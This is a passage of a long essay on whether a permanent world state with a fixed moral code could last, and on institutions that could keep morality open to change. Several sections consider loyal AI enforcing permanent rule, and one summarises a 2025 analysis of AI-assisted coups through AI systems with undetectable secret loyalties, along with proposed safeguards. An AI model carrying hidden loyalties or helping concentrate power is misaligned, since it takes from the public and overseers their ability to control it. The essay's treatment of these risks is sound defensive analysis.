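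AI soldiers would change the calculation even more. Protesting in a crowd is safer partly because human police can't arrest everybody. If machines could punish each of a billion protesters as reliably as they could punish one, *F*(*S*) would stay low however large *S* became. A few very brave people might still protest for the sake of honesty, but their example would not make protesting safer for the next person. Even if everyone joined them, the state could survive without their labour or obedience.

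If the subjects sincerely approve because somebody designed them to, they have no hidden discontent. Rebels would first have to change what people thought, whereas the Iranian protesters had to show people what many of their neighbours already thought. If the design failed for one person in a million, a world of ten billion would have 10,000 scattered dissenters, each of whom would be right to think that almost nobody agreed.

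Under Kuran's formula, even people who privately prefer the government may abandon it if *S* is high enough, as many of the Shah's supporters did when he seemed likely to lose. A convincing false report that everyone else had defected could therefore start a revolt even if everyone liked the regime. A state that controlled the news could probably correct the report before it spread far.

Designed approval might also wear off. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, but people usually judge a government partly by how it treats them. If the designers left people any ability to do this, discontent could return after a bad enough century. If they made approval independent of all experience, popular revolt would be impossible for as long as they could keep making people that way.

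### Evolution and new technology

*Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that nobody could keep making people that way for long enough. Over a million years, or about 40,000 human generations, any inherited trait that helped people resist their rulers and have more children would spread, and the rulers' own descendants would change too. An AI that never changed would eventually meet a trick it couldn't counter, as a cheetah would if gazelles found a new way to escape. If the AI kept adapting, it might keep control, but the post argues that its goals wouldn't be permanent.

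Other contributors reply that a government could edit genes to make people docile, or sterilise everyone and produce children itself. Natural selection works very slowly, and a state that controlled reproduction could undo its effects in every generation. The dilemma about the AI also leaves out the possibility that an AI might keep changing its methods while its goals stay the same, much as a police force learns new techniques without changing the law against murder. Whether anyone can build such an AI depends on the alignment problem, so evolution does not settle the matter.

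Another reply compares the state to animal bodies, which have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. This comparison helps the sceptics more than it seems to, because bodies do lose control of their cells, and many animals die of cancer. Animals have lasted because there are so many of them and the survivors can reproduce, whereas there would be only one world state.

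New technology has changed values much faster than genes have. Forethought says that farming probably led people to accept hierarchy by bringing them together in larger groups, and that printing helped spread Protestantism. Both changed values partly through competition between groups. A world state would have no rival to adopt an invention first. Forethought argues that if the state also had a huge lead and as many loyal AI systems as it needed, an invention would be unlikely to help a weak group with different values overtake it.

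This is convincing about a rebel army with a new weapon, but less so about the state's own interpretation of its code. Even if nobody threatened the state, officials would have to reinterpret terms such as "person" when inventions made their meaning unclear. Technology can therefore still change the state's morality through its own officials, unless the state stops research or all the important inventions already exist.

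### Natural disaster

Drought and famine in northern China helped turn bandits into rebel armies, and in 1644 one of them captured Beijing and ended the Ming dynasty's rule. Manchu forces from beyond the Great Wall took the city a few weeks later. The disaster brought down the regime by helping its human enemies. A world state would face no foreign invaders and could bring in food from regions with good harvests, but if a disaster struck every region at once, there would be nobody outside to help.

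AI officials would not starve, and hungry people could not bring down the government as long as loyal machines kept the peace. Forethought considers whether a harmful program could arise by accident and spread among the AI systems like a disease. Biological viruses evolve through occasional mistakes in copying genes, but error correction would make copying mistakes extremely rare in software. The AI systems would still differ in what they had learned, and the state would have to watch for those differences. An asteroid large enough to melt the Earth's surface could still destroy everything, but such asteroids are far rarer than asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. Anyone relying on a natural disaster to bring change would therefore have a very long wait, and many of the people hoping for it would not survive the disaster.

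### A ruler who changes course

Many European monarchs gave up power without losing a revolution. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) presents the view that they did so because they feared one. It also quotes the economist Roger Congleton, who studied democratic reforms between 1830 and 1930 and disagrees. He found that governments passed essentially all liberal reforms under existing constitutional amendment rules. He also found that no country had a large revolt before each of its reforms, and that in most countries some large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

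If monarchs reformed only out of fear, AI soldiers would remove the motive for reform along with the danger of revolt. But if Congleton is right that reform can also come through persuasion and ordinary procedure, a ruler whom nobody can overthrow might still agree to it. His evidence suggests that this kind of reform is partly independent of popular revolt, though it doesn't show that fear was irrelevant, since a parliament can follow every rule while worrying about the crowd outside.

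A secure ruler might even find it easier to reform. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought a bad government was in most danger when it began to reform. Takagi and Tung (2019) model this as a game in which a dictator first decides whether to make a costly concession. Citizens, who each have some private information about how widespread the grievances are, then decide one after another whether to revolt. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers could ignore this danger and experiment with reform, but would also be under no pressure to do so.

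In the discussion of *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, the original poster observes that China's Communist Party has moved from Mao's central planning to Deng's markets and later to a more assertive nationalism. Another contributor replies that the party's claim to unlimited power never changed. Both can be right, and a world state could also revise many of its rules while still forbidding anyone to question who makes them.

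The founder could close this exit by putting an AI in charge and keeping no way to override it. The founder might regret the code a week later and be as powerless as everyone else to change it. The exit would stay open if the founder kept an override or the state had a planned amendment procedure. It could also close gradually. Forethought points out that founders who are unsure of their values could first make society stable in other ways, then become more certain over hundreds of years. There might then be no single moment that an opponent could identify as the decision.

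### Which exits stay open

A strong point in the sceptics' favour is that a state has to close every exit to last, because any one of them is enough to end it. If seven independent exits each had a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, it would last about 15 years on average. Closing six of them completely would raise the average only to 100 years. To last a million years on average, the regime would also have to reduce the chance from the seventh to one in a million per year.

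80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, also thinks permanent rule would be difficult to achieve. It guesses that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to rule permanently would have about a 5 per cent chance of success, and it puts the overall risk over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. It is very uncertain about these figures, which are low partly because it expects other countries to resist. A dictator who had already united the world would not face that resistance, so the chance of success should be higher.

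The table shows how each assumption would affect the ways such a state could drift, fall or be overturned. "Loyal AI" means AI soldiers, officials and surveillance systems that reliably do what the rulers intend.

| Exit | World state run by people | With loyal AI | With loyal AI and subjects designed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | Closed unless a region breaks away | Closed until aliens arrive | Closed until aliens arrive |
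| Succession | Open | Closed if rulers stop ageing or an AI takes over from them | Closed on the same conditions |
| Elite splits | Open, perhaps wider than now | Open only to those who control the AI | Open only to those who control the AI |
| Popular revolt | Open, with little warning | Almost closed | Closed unless the design fails or wears off |
| Technological change | Open | Open if research continues | Open if research continues |
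| Natural disaster | Open | Almost closed for millions of years | Almost closed for millions of years |
| Ruler's change of mind | Open | Open if somebody can still override the AI | Open on the same condition, but few subjects would ask for a change |

If the state relied on AI, the same loyal systems would guard most of the exits in the first column, so the exits would no longer be independent. Permanence would be much easier to achieve than if the state had to block all seven separately, but one hidden flaw in those systems could reopen several at once. That might free people from the code, or it might leave them under an AI with a code of its own.

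Even if the AI stayed loyal, the morality could still change through continued research or an override, if the rulers allowed either. The subjects could no longer force a change, so they would need someone in power who was still willing to listen to them.

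## Would a fixed morality be a loss if it were benevolent?

Well-fed and peaceful subjects might never ask their rulers for a change. Near the end of Soloviev's book, the Lady says she still doesn't understand why his Antichrist hates God so much, since he seems to be kind. Mr. Z replies that he isn't really kind, and that all that glitters is not gold. Mr. Z can say this only because Soloviev gave the Antichrist a hidden motive. If the Antichrist sincerely loved his subjects and kept every promise, but still fixed one moral code permanently, it would be much harder to say what was wrong with that.

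### Bread and certainty

Fyodor Dostoevsky gave a ruler of roughly this kind a long speech in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story set in sixteenth-century Seville, where Christ returns and the Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal, has him arrested. That night the Inquisitor visits the cell and complains that Christ gave people a freedom most of them can't bear. In the desert, the devil had invited Christ to turn stones into bread, prove himself by a miracle and rule all the kingdoms of the world. Christ refused because he wanted people to follow him freely. The Inquisitor thinks people need what Christ refused. In his view, they want somebody to feed them and settle their conscience, and they want everyone else to believe the same things, because disagreement makes them doubt.

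The Church has therefore accepted the devil's offer on their behalf. It will let people sin and will take the blame itself. Billions will be happy, and only the hundred thousand who govern them will suffer, because they know the truth. Christ answers by kissing the old man, who lets him go.

The Inquisitor predicts that people will give up their freedom for food, because free people will never manage to share food among themselves. That was too gloomy, since many countries now feed nearly everyone and hold free elections. He is more convincing about certainty, because choosing how to live is hard and many people are glad to let an authority do it. But his plan depends on a lie, since he no longer believes in the God he invokes, and his subjects would presumably be less content if they knew. That objection doesn't apply to a ruler with nothing to hide, so the case against one needs a different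 argument.

### A state that would satisfy everyone

Alexandre Kojève, born in Moscow in 1902, supplied one. He wrote his Heidelberg dissertation on Soloviev's religious philosophy, though he later said that nobody could call Soloviev a great philosopher. *The paradoxical anchoring of Kojève's philosophizing* nevertheless finds Soloviev's themes in Kojève's work, above all the end of history, and describes how he defended Dostoevsky's "Man-God" thinkers against Dostoevsky himself. Kojève became famous for his lectures on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, and after the war he was a senior official in the French economics ministry.

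In Kojève's account, as Frost (2023) explains in *Global Governance and Justice*, people want others to recognise them as free and equal. History begins with fights in which each side demands this recognition and refuses to give it, and the loser becomes the winner's slave. The master gains little from the slave's recognition because he doesn't respect the slave. The slave gradually gains a sense of worth by working and changing the world. The struggle can end only when everyone recognises everyone else. Kojève thought this required a universal and homogeneous state, one that covered all humanity and had no privileges of class, race, sex or nationality. It would combine Alexander the Great's ambition for a world empire with St Paul's belief that all Christians were equal before God.

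Kojève and Wendt both expect the desire for recognition to produce a world state, but Kojève also claims that nobody would have a reason to change it. Once the citizens were satisfied, there would be no place for "any new 'discussion' of what has already been established", and Kojève recommends this closed morality.

He also tried to show that permanence would make the state more just. In *Outline of a Phenomenology of Right*, written during the Second World War, he says that a judge is disinterested if anybody could replace the judge and would reach the same decision. In existing societies, "anybody" means only anybody from the ruling group of one society at one moment. A universal state would remove the restriction to one society, and a homogeneous state the restriction to one group. A state that was both would never change, so it would also remove the restriction to one moment.

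This ingenious defence of a fixed code shows only that the judges would have no private interests at stake. They could still share a moral mistake. A court of meat-eaters, for example, may judge fairly between two farmers who both claim a pig and still be wrong about how people should treat pigs.

Kojève would probably deny that a code everybody accepts could be mistaken. He thought there were no moral standards outside history, and that philosophers prove their ideas by getting people to adopt them. By that test, a government that bred its subjects to approve of its code would prove the code true. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the test.

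### Strauss on philosophers and tyrants

The political philosopher Leo Strauss replied to Kojève's review of his book *On Tyranny* in a later edition. As Frost explains, Strauss allowed that a universal state might come about but denied that it could be homogeneous, because people differ in their natural abilities and some will always rule others. Since few people would become wise and the wise don't want to rule, he thought the ruler would probably be an unwise tyrant, who might well destroy the conditions that philosophy needs.

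Every tyranny so far has been local, so its victims have had some chance of escaping. Frost suggests that Strauss may have had in mind Edward Gibbon's description of the Roman Empire as a "safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Somin makes a similar argument about migration, but he is concerned with every citizen, while Strauss is concerned mainly with the few who question what everyone else believes.

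A kind ruler might leave philosophers alone, just as Soloviev's emperor was happy to pay for Bible scholars. Strauss's other objection would still apply. He thought the citizens would resemble Nietzsche's "last man", a comfortable person with no great aims. Anyone who still wanted to do something noble might revolt even with nothing better to propose, and Strauss thought this might be the only great deed left. Kojève's position implies that a successful revolt would only restart history, which would end in the same place. He accepted that humanity in the full sense would disappear, but did not think this a catastrophe, because people would still have art, love and play.

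Kojève has the stronger argument on this point. Frost doubts that most people would side with Strauss, and a parent whose child would otherwise starve is unlikely to regret the loss of heroic deeds. The loss of philosophy is more serious, even though few people practise it, because if a moral code contains a mistake, everyone may depend on somebody being free to point it out.

Soloviev's earlier plan for a world theocracy provided for such critics. Mezhuev (2023), in *Why Did Philosopher Vladimir Solovyov Believe that Russia Will Unite All Humanity?*, explains that the theocracy was to have a prophet as well as an emperor and a high priest. Prophets would need freedom of expression but no political power. In the story, the emperor has Apollonius as his high priest, but Elder John dies for speaking as a prophet.

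### Confident societies and their mistakes

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) gives two reasons to think that any society's moral code probably contains a terrible mistake. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that many members of a society share responsibility for. His first reason is that nearly every past society was guilty of one without knowing it. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams' own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are right, his generation is the first to treat them as common sense, and it would be surprising for one generation to be so special. MacAskill also uses the Romans as an example in *What We Owe the Future*, and concludes that we are extremely unlikely to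 be the first generation to have got everything right.

This argument gives us reason to distrust our own values, but it doesn't depend on those values being right about the Romans. Past societies disagreed with one another about slavery, war, religion and the position of women, so at most one of their codes can have been entirely correct.

Williams' second reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident in each of fifteen independent beliefs, for example that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe, or that our neglect of the world's poor is not one. The chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. If the beliefs were not independent, the chance could be as high as 95 per cent. But he expects a full list to be much longer, and many of the possible mistakes are opposites. A country may punish criminals too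 harshly or too leniently, and may fight too many foreign wars or too few, so it can't make its moral code safe just by being cautious.

Soloviev's emperor has to settle many such matters. He rewards people according to their abilities, which may be unfair to those born with few. He has slaughterhouses strictly supervised but doesn't close them. Williams calculates that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is about as bad as killing a million people.

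A government that can revise its code may eventually notice such a mistake, but a fixed code preserves it. In 1861, as Southern states were seceding, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment to reassure them. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented any later amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. Keeping the country together would have avoided a terrible war, but he doesn't think that would have justified making slavery permanent.

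### Values worth fixing

This advice seems to imply that abolitionists shouldn't have entrenched a ban on slavery either, since they too might have been wrong. That would be a strange conclusion. The advice also doesn't account for the danger that a society open to change will give up values that are right.

Whether to fix a value permanently depends on how sure we are that it is right. Suppose that in each century an open society has a 20 per cent chance of correcting a mistaken practice and a 5 per cent chance of abandoning a correct one. In the long run, it will be right about that practice 80 per cent of the time, so fixing the practice permanently does better only if we are more than 80 per cent sure that it is right. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that slavery is wrong should therefore want a permanent ban, but someone who is 70 per cent sure about the right level of taxation should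 leave it open.

The threshold depends on whether moral change tends to improve values. If societies lost correct values as often as they corrected mistakes, an open society would be right only half the time, and it would make sense to lock in almost anything we believed. The abolition of slavery suggests that correction is more common than loss, at least in recent centuries. But MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was far from inevitable, which makes it weaker evidence of a general tendency.

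A ban on slavery also leaves everybody free to criticise it, whereas slavery silences the people who have most reason to object. MacAskill says that preventing a thorough lock-in may require locking in a few things. Protections for critics are an obvious choice, though it is difficult to entrench them without entrenching much else.

Even a good ban can have bad wording. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 still allows forced labour as punishment for a crime. Southern states later used this exception to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to private companies. A government that made the wording permanent would have made the exception permanent too. It would do better to make the ban's purpose hard to abandon and leave the wording open to improvement.

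### How much would be lost

Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to do the most good impartially. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes the rule with a hypothetical example in which terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody this century. A strong world government would reduce this chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss isn't an existential catastrophe.

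Let *p* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *v* the value of the future if we do, and let *p*′ and *v*′ be the same quantities after some action. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's benefit is

(*p*′ − *p*)*v* + *p*′(*v*′ − *v*).

The world government affects the value of the future in two ways. It makes catastrophe less likely, and it changes how good the future is without one. If the future is worth 100, the first effect adds 1 and the second subtracts 5, so the world is 4 worse off.

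More generally, if a kind but fixed world is worth a share *s* of what we could expect from an open one, uniting the world is worthwhile only if it removes an extinction risk greater than 1 − *s*. The risk has to be above 5 per cent if *s* is 95 per cent, and above 40 per cent if *s* is 60 per cent. If the fixed world is worth almost nothing, hardly any risk is large enough. Much of the disagreement about a benevolent world state is therefore about the size of *s*.

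Maxipok works best if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless, a view that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any society above a certain moral standard will keep improving until it is close to the best. Another is that value has an upper limit that we could reach fairly easily. For example, hardly anyone would give up a world of a hundred billion happy people, with peace, little suffering and a wide choice of cultures, for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

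But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, a mostly happy world could still be terrible overall because of suffering that its code overlooks. A closed code would make that suffering especially hard to notice or stop.

The third argument is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than ordinary ones that only they count for much. There is some evidence for this. Dostoevsky said that before an epileptic seizure he felt a happiness so great that a few seconds of it might be worth ten years of life, and in one survey more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure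 does the same. People also tend to refuse an indefinitely long life of the best experiences if it comes with a 50 per cent risk of death. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position, which seems right, since nobody has observed the best possible life.

The table applies these views to a world that feeds everyone and keeps the peace under one fixed code.

| View | Value of the kind, fixed world | What deserves most effort |
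|---|---|---|
| Decent societies end up near the best | Near the best, if the code lets people keep learning | Preventing extinction and outright tyranny |
| A good life for everyone is close to the best possible | Near the best, unless it hides great suffering | Preventing extinction and mass suffering |
| Only the best uses of resources count for much | Almost nothing, unless the code aims at them | Preventing extinction and any early fixing of values, however kind |
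| Many futures are partly good | A substantial share of the best | Delaying or improving whatever becomes fixed, as well as preventing extinction |

*Beyond Existential Risk* defends the last view. It argues that different groups will probably divide the future's resources, perhaps by settling different stars, and that some will use their share much better than others, so the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal. This argument is less persuasive for a world state with a single code, which could impose the same priorities everywhere. If the code missed something that matters enormously, no independent group would make up for it. All-or-nothing outcomes are therefore more likely under a fixed world morality than in a divided future, although a ruler or the citizens could still spend part of their resources well and waste the rest.

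Uncertainty also makes it harder to hold that a kind world must be nearly ideal or nearly worthless. Suppose we think such a world is worth either 90 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the best future, with equal probability. If the best future is equally good on both views, the expected value is about 45 per cent of it. If we instead hold the value of an ordinary good life constant, the best future is hundreds of times better on the second view, so that view largely determines the result. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the same reasoning would give still more weight to a view on which the best future is a million times better, and so on without limit. This is a good reason to distrust the second method, but it doesn't show that the kind world is worth close to 45 per cent.

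Bostrom's rule can still be defended as a rule of thumb, which is all he claimed for it. By his definition, a permanent moral code that deprived humanity of most of its potential would itself be an existential catastrophe, so his followers could oppose a benevolent world state as strongly as anyone if they thought its mistakes were that serious. But the rule gives poor advice when the loss is moderate, as the losses from a kind ruler's mistakes may often be.

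### Would people find the right morality anyway?

Williams assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. He says that someone who rejects it can escape his argument, but this concedes too much. By his own account, false beliefs about facts can lead to wrongdoing as terrible as false moral beliefs do. A code might forbid the needless killing of self-aware beings, yet fishing fleets could still kill dolphins because nobody had discovered that dolphins were self-aware. So even if morality is only a matter of what people care about, they could later learn a fact that made them regret the code.

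Moral realism doesn't remove the worry either. A ruler could learn the moral truth and not care about it. Even if learning the truth always changed people's motives, a ruler who wanted to keep his current motives could avoid hearing the arguments. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that future rulers might commit their resources to a purpose in advance, so that they couldn't redirect those resources if they later changed their minds.

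Most people's selfish wants are limited, so a vastly richer civilisation might satisfy them with a tiny part of its resources and spend the rest on doing good, even if its members cared about morality only a little. But some selfish wants have no obvious limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to be richer than everybody else. Moral wants can also be mistaken, and people might sincerely devote most of their wealth to building temples to their god.

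If people tend to reach the same moral conclusions in the long run, they do so by arguing, learning and changing what they do, and a fixed code prevents at least the last of these. Anyone who believes in moral convergence therefore has good reason to wait rather than accept a fixed code, because an open society would reach the right morality without anybody imposing it. A benevolent ruler who believed in convergence would have a reason to hurry only if a rival seemed likely to impose something worse first. Even then, the ruler could stop the rival and leave the rest of the code open.

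## How institutions for advanced technology could keep morality open to change

A ruler who stopped a rival and left every other moral question open would still have to make permanent the rule that nobody may close the debate. MacAskill calls this need to fix some rules to keep the rest open the lock-in paradox. In passages quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that if a society fixed nothing, the ideologies that built the strongest armies and crushed their competitors would win, whether or not they were right. He would protect free speech, and he suggests that international law might stop any one country from becoming too populous, as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Happier World's *What is value lock-in*, a video script based on his book, adds more open borders to these proposals, so that people can move to countries whose values they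 prefer.

This is consistent, because a rule that everybody may argue for any moral view fixes only how people can change their moral code. But the rule is also a moral position, and not everybody shares it. Someone who believes that blasphemy endangers souls has a serious reason to want it banned. Under MacAskill's rules, that person could always argue for a ban but never get one.

### Conscience and politics

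In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's idea that few things are worse for people than having to act against their conscience. He notes that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* hardly considers conscience, although its main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery. MacAskill wants open-minded, exploratory values to guide the future. Schliesser replies that a world of deep moral disagreement also contains closed-minded people who dislike moral risk, and that a plan for humanity has to tolerate them. He expects them to resist a plan that ignores them. He also objects that nobody gave MacAskill and his movement the authority to legislate for everyone else.

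In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) also complains that MacAskill is "thoroughly uninterested" in the institutions that prevent empire. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed and none had yet won. Schliesser points out that this was also the Warring States period, when no empire ruled China. He doesn't think moral variety requires war, but he thinks anyone who values moral variety should study those institutions.

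That was a reasonable criticism of the 2022 book, but MacAskill's later work discusses many institutions and includes a draft treaty. The point about conscience is harder to answer, because voting rules that balance one government against another don't protect a person whom all the governments agree to coerce. The German constitution lets people refuse armed service on grounds of conscience, and a world authority could likewise excuse objectors from helping with work they find repugnant, while still forbidding them to build weapons. But Schliesser can't avoid the paradox either, because a society that tolerates closed-minded people still has to stop them from settling the question for everybody.

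### Thresholds and unamendable clauses

The usual way to protect a rule is to make it hard to amend. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block one even if they contain less than 5 per cent of the population. A high threshold protects bad rules as firmly as good ones. It also fails if somebody controls who votes. Germany's Weimar constitution required a two-thirds majority in parliament for amendments. In March 1933 the Nazis arrested or drove out the communist deputies, filled the building with stormtroopers, and won that majority for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament.

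West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was designed to prevent another dictatorship. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democratic government, or the division of the country into states that share in making its laws. Most moral questions remain open. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, and Germany has since legalised homosexuality and same-sex marriage. Even the protected principles may be replaceable, because Article 146 says that the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the new one would have to keep those principles.

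An unamendable clause depends on judges, who may enforce it too little or too much. Honduras had such a clause to stop presidents from serving a second term. In 2015 its Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the president ran again and won. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment intended to let women wear headscarves at universities, although 411 of the 550 members of parliament had voted for it. The court relied on the unamendable principle of secularism, and its ruling removed a disputed moral question from politics. A clause meant to keep debate open should therefore be narrow, so that judges can't use it to settle much else.

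### Powers that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* quotes a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead after roughly that time. If nobody aged, that majority would never die off, so laws would never expire by his reasoning.

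Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless legislators reauthorise them. If AI compressed a century of progress into each decade, a 20-year law would remain in force through two centuries' worth of change. Forethought therefore suggests that laws and institutions could instead lapse after a certain amount of computation. But somebody would have to measure the computation, and a government that ran the data centres could under-report it.

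Hitler's Enabling Act also had an expiry date, four years after it passed, but his parliament renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and he extended it by decree in 1943. The act was also supposed to preserve both chambers of parliament and the president's powers, but within eighteen months Hitler had abolished the upper chamber and taken over the presidency.

Renewal can also become a habit without a dictator. The British Parliament revived income tax as a temporary measure in 1842, and it still lapses every April unless Parliament renews it. Suppose a power lasts ten years at a time and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing. The power then has about a 39 per cent chance of lasting a century, which takes nine renewals, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If habit raises the chance of each renewal to 99.9 per cent, the power has a 91 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

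Expiry dates suit powers better than protections. If a law that protects free speech lapses unless renewed, a majority that wants to silence its critics can let it expire instead of having to repeal it.

### Divided control of force

In 1689 the English Parliament forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without its consent. It also authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who stopped summoning Parliament would soon have had no lawful way to punish deserters. This worked because officers cared about the law. Rulers can also divide the soldiers, but this is dangerous. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir built up a second force, partly to protect himself from his army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and went to war with each other four years later.

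AI could make it much easier to concentrate force. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to carry out a coup. The group could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of an institution, give them secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The proposed safeguards include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to the systems, having several branches of government oversee them, and having armed forces buy their AI from several providers.

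Using several providers should help against secret loyalties. If a plotter had a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of three providers, and the chances were independent, they would have a one in a thousand chance of corrupting all three. But the chances would not be independent if the providers built their systems on the same model.

Requiring an AI to obey the law is a weaker safeguard than it seems. An AI that followed the letter of the Enabling Act would have obeyed Hitler. To refuse, it would have had to judge whether the deputies had voted freely and whether parliament had the right to give its powers away. An AI that could judge such matters well would be a real protection, but it would also be deciding which governments are legitimate, and whoever trained it could influence its judgments.

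### Variety and a right to leave

MacAskill suggests founding charter cities with their own laws, including Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, to test every kind of social theory. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls the idea "extremely quixotic" and almost certainly counterproductive. A Happier World gives Shenzhen as a successful precedent. In 1979 China created a special economic zone there with freer economic rules, and average incomes grew about two-hundredfold over forty years. The experiment inspired reforms in the rest of the country.

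Shenzhen is good evidence that people copy visible economic success, but moral success is harder to see. A city that gave legal rights to pigs might convince nobody outside it. The Communist Party could also have ended the experiment at any time, and it never let Shenzhen test a different kind of government. Charter cities in a world state would likewise depend on the rulers' permission unless they had a right to leave.

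The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede but no way to use it. After Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow passed a secession law that required the support of two-thirds of a republic's voters and then a transition of up to five years. The European Union's rule is much better. A member that gives notice is out after two years even without an agreement on terms, unless every government, including its own, agrees to an extension. Britain used this rule to leave in 2020.

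A state's right to leave a union can also protect an old wrong. The southern American states seceded to keep slavery, and the people they enslaved had no right to leave the South. Individuals therefore need a right to leave their state, in addition to the state's right to leave the union.

### Decisions left for later

Forethought thinks that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide who should own the resources of space or what rights AI systems should have, so any decisions about either should be explicitly temporary. It proposes delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space. Governments could ban certain uses, require other countries' approval for them, or agree to limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on an international agreement. Diplomats might accept such a clause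 easily now, because few expect it to matter soon.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 postponed a decision in a similar way by freezing countries' territorial claims. It has lasted for more than six decades, but nobody has had much to gain by breaking it, whereas the country that led in space technology might gain a great deal by breaking a similar agreement about space.

Postponing a decision can also settle it. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amendments on this point until then. Congress banned the trade as soon as it could, but by then slave traders had brought in tens of thousands more people. Similarly, if companies created billions of AI systems while governments put off deciding whether such systems had rights, the economy could come to depend on the answer being no. A government that wanted to keep the question open would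 have to limit how many of these systems people create before it is answered.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every hard decision to future AI advisers, because some opportunities will pass before good advice is available. For example, rival countries may agree to share power while each is unsure who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

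### The long reflection

In MacAskill's ideal, the long reflection, people would postpone for centuries, if necessary, nearly everything irreversible, including settling other stars, while they worked out what a good society would be. In *Better Futures* (2025), he treats this as one version of "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, many moral views would flourish and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision of the future today.

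Nobody has tried a long reflection, though some governments have tried to represent future generations. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) lists four reforms that John and MacAskill propose: government research institutes, assessments of how laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and houses of parliament that represent future generations. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term. A house of parliament would be harder to abolish, but its members would have to guess what future people will value. They could easily assume that their descendants will agree with them, and so defend present values against change.

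Hanson objects that any body strong enough to enforce the reflection could itself lock in values. His objection applies most strongly at the end of the reflection, because somebody has to decide when humanity has thought for long enough. People who are winning the argument will tend to say that it is over, and those who are losing will ask for more time. It would be safer never to declare the reflection finished and to consider each irreversible step separately. But the enforcing body would then have no natural date for giving up its power, so its mandate would need a fixed expiry date.

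### An Intelsat for AGI

One international organisation reduced its leading member's power at a planned time. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the United States could have built the network alone but wanted allies and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed the support of members with a further 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

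These terms were temporary. The other members had accepted them quickly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and gradually ended an American company's management of the system.

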